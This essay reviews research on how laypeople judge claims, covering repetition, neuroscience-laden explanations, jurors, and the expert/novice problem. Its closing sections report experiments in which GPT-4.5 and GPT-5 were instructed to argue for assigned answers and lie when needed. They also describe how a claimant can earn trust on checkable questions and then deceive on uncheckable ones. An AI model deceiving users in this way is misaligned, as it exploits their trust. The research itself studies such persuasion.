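Plausibility is how well a statement fits what the hearer already believes. A statement can be highly plausible even if it is badly printed and new to the reader. In Bayes' rule, plausibility belongs in the starting odds, before the hearer considers who made the claim or how well they put it. It is therefore only as reliable a guide to truth as the hearer's existing beliefs.

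The trivia experiments show how judging claims by their plausibility can mislead people. The first experiment in *Judging fast and slow* used statements that hardly anyone could know to be true or false, such as one about how long a wombat takes to digest a meal. Participants accepted 61% of the false statements and 52% of the true ones. The likelihood ratio was below 1, so they would have done better to reverse every judgment. In an earlier test, other people had found the false statements very slightly more plausible than the true ones. The researchers had selected the statements this way by accident, but a dishonest person can do it deliberately, by choosing the falsehood that best fits what the audience believes.

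In 2015 Lisa Fazio and her colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer by about as much when people had relevant knowledge as when the statements were obscure. They proposed that people rely first on the feeling of ease and search their knowledge only if that feeling is missing. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compares this with a model in which people search their knowledge first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. The older data fitted both models about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to distinguish between the models, supported the one in which people search their knowledge first.

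If that is right, knowledge does protect people, provided that it comes to mind. More time alone isn't enough. In *Judging fast and slow*, one group had 650 milliseconds to answer and another had as long as they liked, and repetition influenced both groups equally. The result was the same in further experiments with easy statements, for which most people have the relevant knowledge.

Repetition can make a claim seem truer even when it contradicts something people care about. Jiang and colleagues tested convictions, rather than knowledge of trivia, among Americans who accept climate science. In their second experiment, 110 participants gave climate-sceptical claims an average truth rating of 3.18 out of 6 when the claims were new and 3.78 when they were repeated. Ratings for claims in line with climate science rose from 3.70 to 4.56. Participants favoured claims that agreed with their views,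 but they rated sceptical claims they had read once before about as true as climate-science claims they had never seen.

Even the 36 participants in the most worried group, the "Alarmed", rated sceptical claims higher when they had seen them before (3.50 against 2.97). These figures are rough because each participant judged only four sceptical claims, and the researchers had to exclude 77 of the 197 people who completed the study for looking up answers or failing a bot check. It is also unknown whether the change lasts longer than the 15 minutes the researchers waited. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that strong views are enough to cancel the effect of repetition.

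Evidence is mixed on whether repetition makes extremely implausible statements seem truer. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it did not reliably do so. *The illusory truth effect*, a research review by Udry and Barber (2024), concludes that repetition increases belief even in implausible claims. Some experimenters have found that repetition increases belief in the statement that the Earth is a perfect square.

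Both results could be right. If repetition always multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.87, a statement that 50 out of 100 people would accept when new gains about 15 more believers, while one that only 1 out of 100 would accept gains about one more. The smaller increase would be easy to miss in a study of a few hundred people, but it could still matter for a claim that reaches millions.

### When ease is a good guide

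Relying on familiarity makes sense in many environments. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, point out that people tend to choose trustworthy friends and reliable newspapers, so what they hear repeatedly is more likely to be true than what they have never heard. Repetition can also be a sign of truth when people don't choose their sources well. A fact has one true version and any number of false ones, so people who find things out separately will agree on the true version more often than on any particular false one. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate, as long as the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes.

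How much evidence a repetition adds depends on whether the source checked the claim independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is twice as likely to make it if it is true. After one source, the odds are 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the claim is true. A second source that checked for itself raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second source copied the first, the odds stay at 2 to 1. In both cases, the repetition makes the sentence easier to read. For example, someone who has read Donut Lab's figure of 409 watt-hours per kilogram in five news articles has seen the same measurement each time.

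Ease that comes from the argument itself can be informative too. Jiang and colleagues note that a coherent and valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, and in that case the ease does reflect something about quality. The trouble is that readers can't readily tell this ease from the kind that comes with clear print or a skilled writer, and an LLM can now supply the skilled writing for any conclusion. (Technical wording may impress people for other reasons, since it is seldom easy to read.)

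What repetition does to a person's judgement therefore depends on who decides what gets repeated. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between its effects on true and false statements, so repetition doesn't by itself help anyone tell them apart. Take someone who accepts 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 2, and apply the 1.87 from the database:

| Claims the person has met before | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Likelihood ratio |
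|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Only the true ones | 74% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Only the false ones | 60% | 44% | 1.35 |

The person is equally capable in every row. The changes would probably be smaller for news, because the effect is weaker for headlines than for trivia.

Someone who controls how often a claim is repeated may still repeat it too much. Bell and colleagues cite research in which an advertising message repeated many times began to seem less true, because people recognised an attempt to persuade them. But Jiang and colleagues cite experiments in which truth ratings for trivia kept rising through 16 exposures. The results may differ because advertisements, unlike trivia, have an obvious motive.

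People do not seem to adjust much when a repeated statement comes from a suspect source. In the first experiment by Bell and colleagues, 527 participants read 60 statements about products, some labelled as advertising and others as results of scientific studies. Advertising made up 60% of the statements for half the participants and 20% for the other half. They later rated these statements and 60 new ones, and the repeated statements seemed truer. Neither the label nor the share of advertising made a significant difference. In the experiments on news feeds, by contrast, people's intuitions did adapt to the mix of true and false headlines.

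The second experiment differed only in that a new group of 519 participants had to judge whether each statement was true when they first saw it, instead of just reading it. These participants later rated repeated and new statements as equally true, and rated the repeated statements labelled as advertising slightly lower than the other repeated ones. Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a statement store their verdict along with it, and can sometimes recall that verdict instead of relying on how true the statement feels.

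The protection has limits. An earlier study found that the effect came back when participants waited a week before the second rating, presumably because they had forgotten their first judgements. In the first of Mikell and Powell's experiments, participants who began with a true/false quiz did not rate the statements from it as truer than new ones, but the false statements in the quiz still shifted their judgement of claims that those statements implied.

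Both of Bell's experiments used invented brands, so participants could not have known which statements were true. Judging the statements at the start kept repetition from making them seem truer, but it could not help participants identify the true ones.

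## Can a layperson tell a sound technical explanation from an empty one?

A technical explanation gives a reader more to judge than a single statement does. Most people can only guess whether a claim about how long a wombat takes to digest a meal is true. An explanation also offers a reason, and readers can ask whether that reason would account for the finding, even if every fact in it is new to them. To test how well people do this, psychologists wrote explanations that contain no reason.

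### Circular explanations

In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues asked people how satisfying they found various explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. For example, someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when 50% do.

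Each finding had four explanations. The table paraphrases those for the curse of knowledge, based on the slightly edited versions in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024).

| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without neuroscience** | People find it hard to take someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. They are much better at judging what they know themselves. |
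| **With neuroscience** | Brain scans show that the curse arises from frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | Brain scans show that the curse arises from frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. They are much better at judging what they know themselves. |

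The circular version only repeats that people judge others' knowledge badly, which would fit just as well if they had guessed too low. The good version explains why they guess too high, since people who project their own knowledge onto others will overestimate what others know. The sentence about brain scans names a brain region without explaining why activity there would raise the guess, so it improves neither version.

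Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. But adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations and lowered the experts' ratings of the good ones. Psychologists call the effect on non-experts the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations.

Later research has confirmed the effect and shown that it is small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with more than 13,000 participants, all laypeople. The average effect was g = 0.25, so a randomly chosen explanation with neuroscience gets a higher rating than one without it about 57 times in 100. The true effect may be smaller, since small studies that found nothing seem to have gone unpublished.

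The effect also depended on what the experimenters asked. With eight outlying experiments left out, adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised ratings of how satisfying or understandable it was by 0.28, but raised agreement with its main point by only 0.09.

Careless thinking doesn't seem to explain the effect either. The cognitive reflection test, the best predictor of how well people judge headlines, has not predicted who falls for irrelevant neuroscience. In the meta-analysis, expertise in the relevant field was the only characteristic that consistently protected people.

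### A small preference for the better explanation

Väth and colleagues ran their own online experiment with 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each person rated up to four explanations, one of each kind, on a scale from −3 to +3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. People at every level of expertise preferred the good explanations, but the gap is small given that the circular ones explained nothing.

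Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, while experts rated circular explanations lower when they contained it. Yet experts were not significantly better than anyone else at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some gave circular explanations two or three points. Väth and colleagues suggest experts overestimate how well they understand their own field. Perhaps experts also fill in the missing reason from memory without noticing that the text doesn't give it.

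The choice of example matters a good deal in these experiments, as ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. Väth and colleagues had used one example, the curse of knowledge, for years in a classroom exercise with a total of 887 students. In that exercise, the neuroscience made the good explanation look worse. On a scale from −2 to +2, its average rating was 0.83 without the brain scans and 0.28 with them. The two circular versions scored close to zero. The pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part, so a single class could easily have produced a different result.

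People judge explanations better when they can compare two of them. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) showed participants a good explanation and a circular one side by side and asked which was more satisfying. Participants could also call the two equal, so someone choosing at random would pick the good one a third of the time.

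| Which explanation mentioned the brain | Good explanation chosen |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

When both explanations mentioned the brain, people couldn't use the mention to choose between them and seem to have judged the rest of the content. When only the circular one mentioned it, many took that as a sign of quality. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff", though another dismissed the same material as "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes". The drop in the last row came mainly from the undergraduates, possibly because they were studying psychology at the time and had learned to expect a good answer to mention the brain.

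Readers outside the laboratory seldom get such a pair. They usually see one explanation, written by someone who wants them to accept it.

### What makes an explanation look better than it is

In another experiment, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins compared explanations that used plain phrases such as "brain scans" with ones that used technical terms such as "parietal lobe" and "fMRI scans" (functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks activity in the brain). Both kinds scored higher than explanations that left out the brain, but the technical ones scored no higher than the plain ones.

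Pictures of brains don't seem to make explanations much more convincing. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, traced the belief that they do to two widely cited studies, one of which had not tested images. They found little support for the belief in later research.

People may instead have a general preference for explanations that appeal to something more fundamental. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, describe their earlier experiment covering six sciences. Irrelevant chemistry made explanations in biology seem better, much as irrelevant neuroscience did in psychology, though the effect was somewhat stronger for neuroscience. This preference is reasonable up to a point, because atoms do explain a lot about molecules, and a reader who has met many good explanations of that sort will expect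 the next one to look similar. It misleads only when the lower-level detail doesn't help explain the phenomenon, which is hard to notice without knowing what the detail should explain.

Where the writer puts the detail may affect whether readers see this. For one of the findings in the 2015 experiments, the neuroscience was in a separate sentence from the explanation and had little effect. Several participants remarked that the explanation never connected the brain area to the finding. The gap would have been harder to spot if the same words had been part of the explanation.

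Length helps too. Irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation longer, so Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins separated the two by padding some explanations with empty psychological wording and trimming others. On the scale from −3 to +3, the average ratings were:

| | Higher | Lower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or circular | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
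| Long or short | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Given how widely the ratings varied, a gap of 0.71 points means that a randomly chosen good explanation is rated higher than a circular one about 61 times in 100. The equivalent figure for true and false headlines was 79, though the two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable. Length and neuroscience had independent effects. If those effects add up, making a circular explanation long and including neuroscience closes 0.45 points of its 0.71-point gap with a short, good explanation that has no neuroscience.

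The 2018 paper also reports other research finding that people prefer explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an empty label, such as naming a tendency and then giving that name as its cause.

Equations can impress people in the same way. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to read the abstracts of two studies and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One study was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. One abstract, chosen at random, had an added sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

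The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as large among the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, as among those who had read 10 to 100.

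Eriksson's result comes from one experiment with one equation, and attempts to repeat a related finding have failed. A 2014 study reported that adding a trivial chart made people believe more strongly that a drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications with 623 people in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017). Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so, though the chart seemed to improve understanding very slightly. Because they tested charts and not equations, their results neither confirm nor refute Eriksson's, but they are a reason not to assume that everything that looks scientific is persuasive.

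### When an explanation is too easy

Clear writing can lead laypeople to rely too much on their own judgment. *When science becomes too easy* (2017), by Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues at the University of Münster, compared laypeople's reactions to articles written for the general public and for experts. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants agreed more with a claim when the supporting article was written for the general public. They were also more confident in their own understanding and felt less need to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

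Scharrer's team thinks that simple articles give readers the impression that they have a fairly complete picture, as Times Higher Education reported in *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. A difficult text reminds them that the subject is complicated. This is related to the effect of processing fluency on repeated statements, but here the ease of reading also changes how much readers think they know, and so whether they ask anyone else.

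Some of this confidence is justified. The University of Cologne describes an experiment in which simpler language and pictures helped viewers understand video summaries of scientific studies. Viewers also found the simpler videos more credible and felt better able to evaluate the studies. But understanding a summary and evaluating the study behind it are different abilities. A viewer who follows every sentence can tell whether the account is coherent, but not whether the researchers measured the right thing.

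Technical material makes readers more cautious in the easiness effect and more satisfied in the allure of neuroscience, perhaps because the studies used different kinds of text. Scharrer's expert articles were hard to read throughout, while Weisberg's explanations were a few plain sentences with a reference to the brain. If both effects are real, the text most likely to persuade a layperson is an easy one with a little science in it, which describes both a good popular article and a good sales brochure.

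Both effects may depend on what readers already believe. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, found that easy texts influenced readers who already held beliefs about the subject, but only when the claim agreed with those beliefs. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (2014) reported that people rated neuroscience studies more highly only when the conclusions confirmed what they already thought. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins point out that this experiment had no comparison without neuroscience, so it may have measured only people's preference for conclusions they already agree with.

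### Jurors and expert evidence

Jurors judge technical evidence as laypeople, and a defendant's freedom can depend on how well they do it. The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* explains that the first experiments on the allure of neuroscience prompted much of the research on brain evidence in trials. If mentioning the frontal lobe can make an empty explanation satisfying, a brain scan might sway a jury.

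Mock trials have mostly not supported this. Brain images on their own usually leave verdicts unchanged. When neuroscience does affect a decision, it is often relevant to it. In one experiment, evidence of brain damage made mock jurors much less likely to recommend the death penalty for highly dangerous defendants. Someone who thinks brain damage makes a person less blameworthy has a reason, good or bad, for that choice. The same evidence can also count against a defendant, because it suggests that the defendant will remain dangerous.

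Noticing a badly designed study is harder. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez (2009) had people eligible for jury service read about a child abuse trial in which a defence expert described an experiment on witnesses' memory. Some read about a sound experiment. Others read about one with no control group, one with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the participants. They rated the sound experiment higher than the one without a control group, but no higher than the other two.

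A missing control group is probably the easiest of these flaws to see, because people make comparisons in everyday life and may notice when one is missing. To spot a confound, a reader has to think of another explanation for a result that the expert has already explained.

Jurors can discount technical evidence when someone else points out a flaw in it. In 2011 David McCabe and colleagues gave 330 potential jurors a summary of a criminal trial. More jurors voted to convict when the summary included an fMRI lie-detection test indicating that the defendant was lying than when it included a polygraph test or no test. When the cross-examination questioned whether fMRI lie detection works, the extra convictions disappeared. This is encouraging for courtrooms, where each side has a motive to look for weaknesses in the other's evidence. But the experiment didn't test whether jurors would also discount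 a test that works if the cross-examination attacked it just as confidently.

### What a reader can find in the text

Some flaws are in the text itself, and others lie in what the writer did before writing it.

| Flaw | What would reveal it | Can a lay reader find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Circularity | Comparing the reason with the finding | Often, but less often if the explanation is long or mentions the brain |
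| Contradiction | Two statements in the same text | Yes, if both are in terms the reader understands |
| Conflict with known facts | The reader's own knowledge | As far as that knowledge reaches |
| No comparison group | The description of the study | Sometimes |
| Wrong method or confound | Knowing how such studies go wrong | Seldom |
| Omitted evidence | Other research on the subject | Not from the text |
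| Fabricated data | The original records, or a repeat of the study | Not from the text, unless the figures are absurd |

A layperson may not notice even when a technical text contradicts itself. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* reports an experiment on how people judge manuscripts, in which an abstract deliberately misstated a result as p < .001 instead of p = .01. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) A statistician can find an error like this by recalculating the value from the other numbers, but to anyone else both versions look equally precise.

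Wording can hide a weakness in the method as well. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* reports experiments in which participants rated abstracts as better research when the wording was statistical and left causation unclear than when it was openly causal. The difference was about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, larger than the gap between good and circular explanations. Scientists are often right to be cautious about causes, but a writer can adopt cautious wording without improving the study.

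The flaws in the last two rows of the table are the hardest for laypeople to detect, as the curse of knowledge example shows. Suppose the researchers had invented the 80% figure, or had run four experiments and reported only the one that worked. The good explanation in the first table would read exactly as it does now. A reader would be as likely to accept it as if the research were honest, so the likelihood ratio for these flaws is 1. Studying the explanation more carefully would not raise the ratio, because the evidence of these flaws is in the laboratory's records and the three unreported experiments.

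## Can people judge the claimant when they cannot judge the claim?

A reader who can't find the flaws in a text can still ask whether its author has been right before, who paid for the work, and whether other experts agree. Philosophers disagree about how much a layperson can learn from the answers. Experiments with AI advisers have tested whether people learn from the author's track record, the most promising of these kinds of evidence.

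### Two experts who disagree

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that experts' superior knowledge gives them rational authority over laypeople, who lose some intellectual independence as a result. He opens with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees that people depend on experts but denies that this leaves them without evidence.

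Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes Hardwig to mean that laypeople trust experts blindly, and asks whether they can do better. He considers a novice who has no opinion on a subject worth relying on and hears two experts contradict each other. Trusting experts in general doesn't help, because they can't both be right. Goldman compares the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

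He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have about experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, third parties' assessments of them (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Levy (2024) objects to all five in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He accepts that people use them and that they often work. But he thinks they fail where people most need them, in lasting public disputes such as the one over climate change, because novices lack the expertise to apply them properly.

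### Arguments, credentials and interests

Most of what experts say in support of their views is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. But a novice can still watch two experts debate, and if one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone has practised.

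Levy replies that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. He seems right that novices can be fooled by answers that merely sound good, since many readers accept circular explanations. But a novice can notice when an expert doesn't answer. For example, anyone could see that Donut Lab would not name its cell's chemistry, even without knowing what the answer should be.

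Credentials are other experts' word that someone has mastered a field. Levy objects that relying on them only moves the problem, since the novice must now decide whose word to take about the experts. In lasting disputes, both sides also have people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the campaigners whom historians have called merchants of doubt. So a medical degree may help a patient choose a doctor over a salesman, but it doesn't help when the choice is between two doctors.

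A claimant's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have paid for studies of better drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a company-funded report's praise for a drug is weak evidence, while its criticism is worth taking seriously.

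Guerrero (2017), in *Living with Ignorance*, points out that an expert whose interests differ from the novice's is not necessarily deceiving anyone, though the novice has to take the possibility seriously. Levy objects that each side can accuse the other of having such interests. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists need grants and want prestige, which is true of most scientists. A novice would have to know a lot about how the research works to judge whether those incentives distort it as much as industry money does.

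Levy attacks a broader claim than the one Goldman makes. Goldman says only that if one expert has a clear reason to mislead and the other has none, a novice who knows nothing else should prefer the second. He also concedes that novices will struggle to detect a bias shared by a whole field.

### When a second expert adds nothing

Goldman shows that an expert who merely follows another expert adds no evidence, just as a news article that copies another adds none. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, but a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

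His argument uses the likelihood ratio. For one expert, X, it is

P(X accepts the claim, if it is true) / P(X accepts the claim, if it is false)

If a second expert, Y, also accepts the claim, the novice should multiply this by

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

If a follower always agrees with X, the top and bottom of the second fraction are both 1, so the fraction equals 1 and doesn't change the result. The same happens if the follower repeats only some of what X says, as long as the follower is no more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one.

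Suppose that X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that the claim was as likely to be true as false before anyone spoke:

| Second expert | Agrees when X accepts a true claim | Agrees when X accepts a false claim | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 | 80% |
| Repeats everything X says | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |
| Repeats 40% of what X says | 40% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
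| Studies X's reasons and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Investigates separately, as accurately as X | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |

The value of a second expert's agreement depends on whether that expert would have caught the first one's mistake. A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose three experts like X investigate separately and accept a claim, while a fourth rejects it and ten followers repeat the rejection. The odds are still 16 to 1 that the claim is true.

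Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement can sometimes count as evidence even when people did not form their views independently. He says Goldman's proof assumes, without justification, that followers repeat true and false claims equally often. The arithmetic is sound if they do, but followers may have chosen their leader well. If a hundred doctors adopt a colleague's opinion because they have seen her diagnoses turn out right, their agreement gives a novice some evidence that she is reliable.

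Levy worries that when people who reject a scientific consensus call it groupthink, as they often do, a novice can't easily show that they are wrong. Scientists routinely depend on one another. Some papers have hundreds of authors, and a biologist may rely on evolutionary theory without being an expert in it. Only someone who knows the field can tell how much dependence is too much.

Goldman thinks novices can often assume that scientists are at least partly independent, because they expect scientists to criticise one another. That is reasonable where rivals would gain by finding a mistake. But he rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that novices should assume independence whenever they know nothing to the contrary. Experts in the same field have often learned from the same people, even if they have never influenced each other.

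### Track records

Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. But it seems that a novice who can't answer the questions in a field also can't tell whether the expert's earlier answers were right.

His solution is that a question too hard for a novice now can become easy later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Likewise, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a repair worked. Guessing rarely explains such success when there are many options, as when a doctor chooses among thousands of medicines. Luck is more plausible on yes-or-no questions, where one guesser in 16 gets four right in a row. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others or train them.

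Some fields give non-experts no way to test who is an expert. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls such a field a cognitive island if it also isn't linked to another field that has a test. Morality and art are plausible examples. A novice there may choose a bad teacher, learn bad judgement and then use it to choose more bad teachers. Battery chemistry is not an island because, although hardly anyone can read a voltage curve, non-experts can see whether a battery-powered motorcycle runs.

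Even good tests may cover only part of what the novice wants to know. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces a driver's brake pads. If the new pads work, the driver can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In large disputes, experts may not even agree on what happened. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, yet other evidence suggests that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions.

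Levy adds that if a track record could settle a lasting dispute, people would have used it already. This is a good point, but it justifies pessimism only about lasting disputes. Track records have already failed to settle those, so they are unrepresentative of the claims people meet. For example, nobody has yet tried and failed to use track records to settle a new company's claims about a new battery.

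Levy concludes more broadly that Goldman's criteria let people extend trust they already have, but don't help them decide whom to trust in the first place. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor. Climate sceptics also check credentials, but they trust different institutions to issue them. Levy would therefore put less effort into advising novices and more into making signs of reliability harder to fake, as trade associations and stock exchanges did when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

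That describes credentials and consensus well, but it fits track records less well when people can see the results for themselves. For example, nobody needs to trust an institution to know whether a predicted solar eclipse happened. Track records could therefore give people a starting point for judging claimants, provided that they notice when a claimant has been wrong and remember it the next time.

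### The cues people use

People readily respond to a speaker's standing. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed about 10,000 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements credited to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people found the scientist more credible, though this preference was weaker among participants who were more religious. Participants may have assumed that the scientist meant something they had failed to understand. That is usually sensible, but here it would have made nonsense more believable.

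People also rely more on advisers who have been right before, according to experiments reviewed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In some of these experiments, participants recognised bad advisers without being told the correct answers. One asked people to date historical events, where an adviser who dated the US Constitution to 1450 would be obviously unreliable. But these advisers mostly gave only a number or a choice, so they couldn't explain away a bad answer, as an LLM can.

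### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn how far to trust an adviser that can argue. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asks what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe drops a rock into the water. The level falls, because the rock pushes aside more water when the canoe is holding it up than when it lies on the bottom. In a preliminary test, only 19% of students got this right. In the first two experiments, participants averaged 49%, about what guessing would give.

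Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in short text conversations. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI LLM, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and to lie if necessary. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant on two of these and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question, it always disagreed.

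Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, so they knew how often the adviser had been right. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the correct answers? | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
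| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: Answer with no explanation | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: Answer with no explanation | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser answered it correctly half the time. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions was as persuasive as one that had been right on all four. Even with feedback, 61% of participants took advice from an adviser that had given them only wrong answers.

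In Experiment 3, the adviser had the harder task of talking students out of a correct answer they felt sure of. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the fifth question, they chose the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. With feedback, the adviser persuaded 67% of the students for whom it had always been right and 21% of those for whom it had always been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

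The 67% probably reflects good judgement rather than gullibility. When participants in these experiments were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a success rate from a few trials, gives an adviser with four right answers out of four a five-in-six chance of being right next time. Someone who knew both figures should have thought the adviser about 80% likely to be right when the two of them disagreed. For an adviser with four wrong answers, the same calculation gives 14%. So with feedback, most participants leaned towards the answer that the evidence made more likely.

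They gave up a correct answer because the adviser had built a good record and then lied. A dishonest claimant can build such a record deliberately, by being accurate about everything people can check, and then lie about the one thing they can't. Goldman's eclipse example leaves out this danger because an astronomer has nothing to gain from a false prediction.

### Noticing without learning

In Experiment 2, participants without feedback rated the adviser that was always right as mistaken less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). They were also less easily persuaded during the first four conversations when an adviser argued for a wrong answer. But none of this made a difference by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

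People were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. After Experiment 1, participants whose adviser was always wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters because a person can still use an honest but ignorant adviser on easier subjects, while a dishonest one may be most dangerous on subjects it understands well.

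Trust in the AI advisers was high from the start. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before GPT-5 had any record, it persuaded 83% of participants who disagreed with it. Human advisers, who were other participants asked to argue for an assigned answer, persuaded 50%. A perfect record made GPT-5 much more persuasive than a mixed record did, but made little difference for human advisers.

The human advisers' explanations may have been the reason. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". After hearing that, a listener may think the adviser's earlier success was luck. If so, people were combining the record with what they had heard, rather than ignoring it. This works against an honest person who knows the answer but explains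 it badly.

These percentages may not apply directly to everyday life. The first three experiments used students at one American university, who earned course credit and had no financial reason to be right. GPT-4.5 is an old model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Experiment 4 used a newer model and American adults recruited online, but all of them received feedback, so nobody has shown that the result without feedback holds for that group. Five short conversations in one sitting are very different from months of use. Hardly any real adviser is wrong every time, although one that is wrong only occasionally would be harder to detect.

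The effect of feedback is more convincing than any single percentage, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. It also fits Goldman's account. People can use a track record when someone tells them which answers were right, but they don't reliably compile one themselves. For most questions people ask a chatbot, nobody tells them whether the answer was right.

### When the truth has an advantage

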